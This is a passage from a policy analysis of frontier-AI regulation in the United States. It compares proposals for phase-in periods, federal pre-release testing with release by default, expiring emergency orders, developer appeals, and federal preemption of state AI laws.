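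The start date of a grace period affects how correlated developers' exposure is. If it starts when a law passes, every developer already above the threshold takes on the duty on the same day. If it starts when each developer crosses the threshold, developers that cross at different times take on the duty at different times, which also spreads out the demand for auditors. Illinois takes this second approach, giving new large developers 90 days before their audit duties begin.

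A longer phase-in gives developers more time to rush out models under the old rules and leaves the public less protected in the meantime. Phase-ins therefore suit audits and paperwork better than restrictions on a model that is already dangerous.

### Review deadlines and release by default

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes compulsory federal testing of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluated OpenAI's Sol, would run the tests. If CAISI did not finish by the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

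A deadline prevents the open-ended wait that followed the June order against Anthropic. The length of the period also matters to developers. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the federal order's 30-day period replaced an earlier plan for 90 days.

Release by default works worst when developers cross a threshold together. Suppose an agency has 30 days to review each model, and each review takes its full staff 15 days. It can review five models in time if they arrive a month apart, but if they all arrive on the same day, it can finish only two, and the other three go on sale without a complete test. If the law required developers to wait for their reviews instead, the last one would wait 75 days. The agency could hire enough staff for the busiest month, or test the models with the most worrying early results first.

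OpenAI would also let developers share models with other evaluators before or during the federal review, and argues against "a single institutional gatekeeper". Outside testers could catch CAISI's mistakes, but the proposal would not require developers to delay a release because of the testers' findings. OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing models promptly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to define thresholds, measure models or qualify assessors.

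Emergency orders can also expire by default. Under ARI's plan, a senior official could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the June order against Anthropic, which lasted until the end of the month, would have lapsed after three days unless the government had gone to court. However, a judge without technical expertise, or without time to study classified evidence, might let a dangerous model back online.

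### Advance notice and appeal

Officials can reduce mistakes by publishing their standard, telling a developer what they have found and letting it respond before they act. Anthropic proposes that an agency hold all equally capable models to the same standard, and that developers be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. One version would let the agency act only by filing a lawsuit, with temporary measures for imminent danger. According to Parekh, Amodei has since called for a defined administrative process to prevent what he considers arbitrary and secretive decisions.

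An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal the organisation's decisions, first to the government agency supervising it and then to a federal court. The organisation would be stronger than the voluntary standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning.

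Appeals are especially valuable when developers share a test. If the test is wrong for all five developers, one successful appeal can correct the error for all of them, whereas five unrelated mistakes would need five appeals. But an appeal takes longer to prepare if the developer can't see the standard, as with the federal government's classified cyber tests. Officials could publish the required level of performance and the general method while keeping the test questions secret. The developer could then challenge the method without learning how to train its model to pass.

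Notice doesn't help in a real emergency, when a few days' warning could let attackers keep using a dangerous model. It works much better for decisions about unreleased models, because a delay leaves the public no worse off.

### One federal rule or many

A single national rule would spare developers from dealing with several regulators and give competitors the same duties wherever they were based. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could count training compute differently, so that one state covered a model that another exempted. The federal government also has expertise and access that no state can fully replicate, as OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues. This is a strong argument for federal testing, particularly of weapons and cyber abilities, where officials may need classified information, but a weaker one for stopping states from requiring audits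 or incident reports.

Congress has considered a uniform approach in the Great American AI Act, a House draft released on 4 June 2026. The draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Lori Trahan, one of the two members behind it, is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

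Legislators have already learned from what different states tried, which is the best evidence for letting states differ. CSIS describes the states as test beds where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included that duty. From 2028, Illinois's audits will show whether outside checks find problems that published safety frameworks miss. A federal freeze could end the audits before they produced any results.

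State laws protect less well against a regulator's error when they copy one another. California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, so a mistake in that number would affect all three. Even European and American rules have some common origins. CSIS points out that Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of California's 2025 report on frontier AI, also helped lead work on the EU's Code of Practice.

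The strictest large market may also set the rule for everyone, which the law professor Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in the case of the EU. Suppose three governments each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly holding back a model. If the developer can sell the model wherever it is allowed, the chance that it is unavailable in all three markets is 0.8 per cent. If the developer has to follow the strictest government everywhere, that chance rises to 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under a single government.

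Developers can often separate markets by country, as Google did with Bard, but Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality in June. Training rules are also hard to confine to one market, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why frontier AI laws resemble one another, since President Biden's 2023 order influenced legislators in both the EU and the American states. That is evidence about how legislators copy rules, but it is little evidence about whether companies will apply the strictest one worldwide.

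Congress could reduce duplicate work without making every rule the same. Under ARI's plan, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. States could still go further, and the federal law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Under Anthropic's proposal, federal law would override state laws only where Congress had enacted a rigorous federal regime, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Under both plans, developers would still have to track each state's additions.

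Parekh reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any ordinary bill would still need President Trump's signature, and his administration wants a light federal law that overrides state rules.
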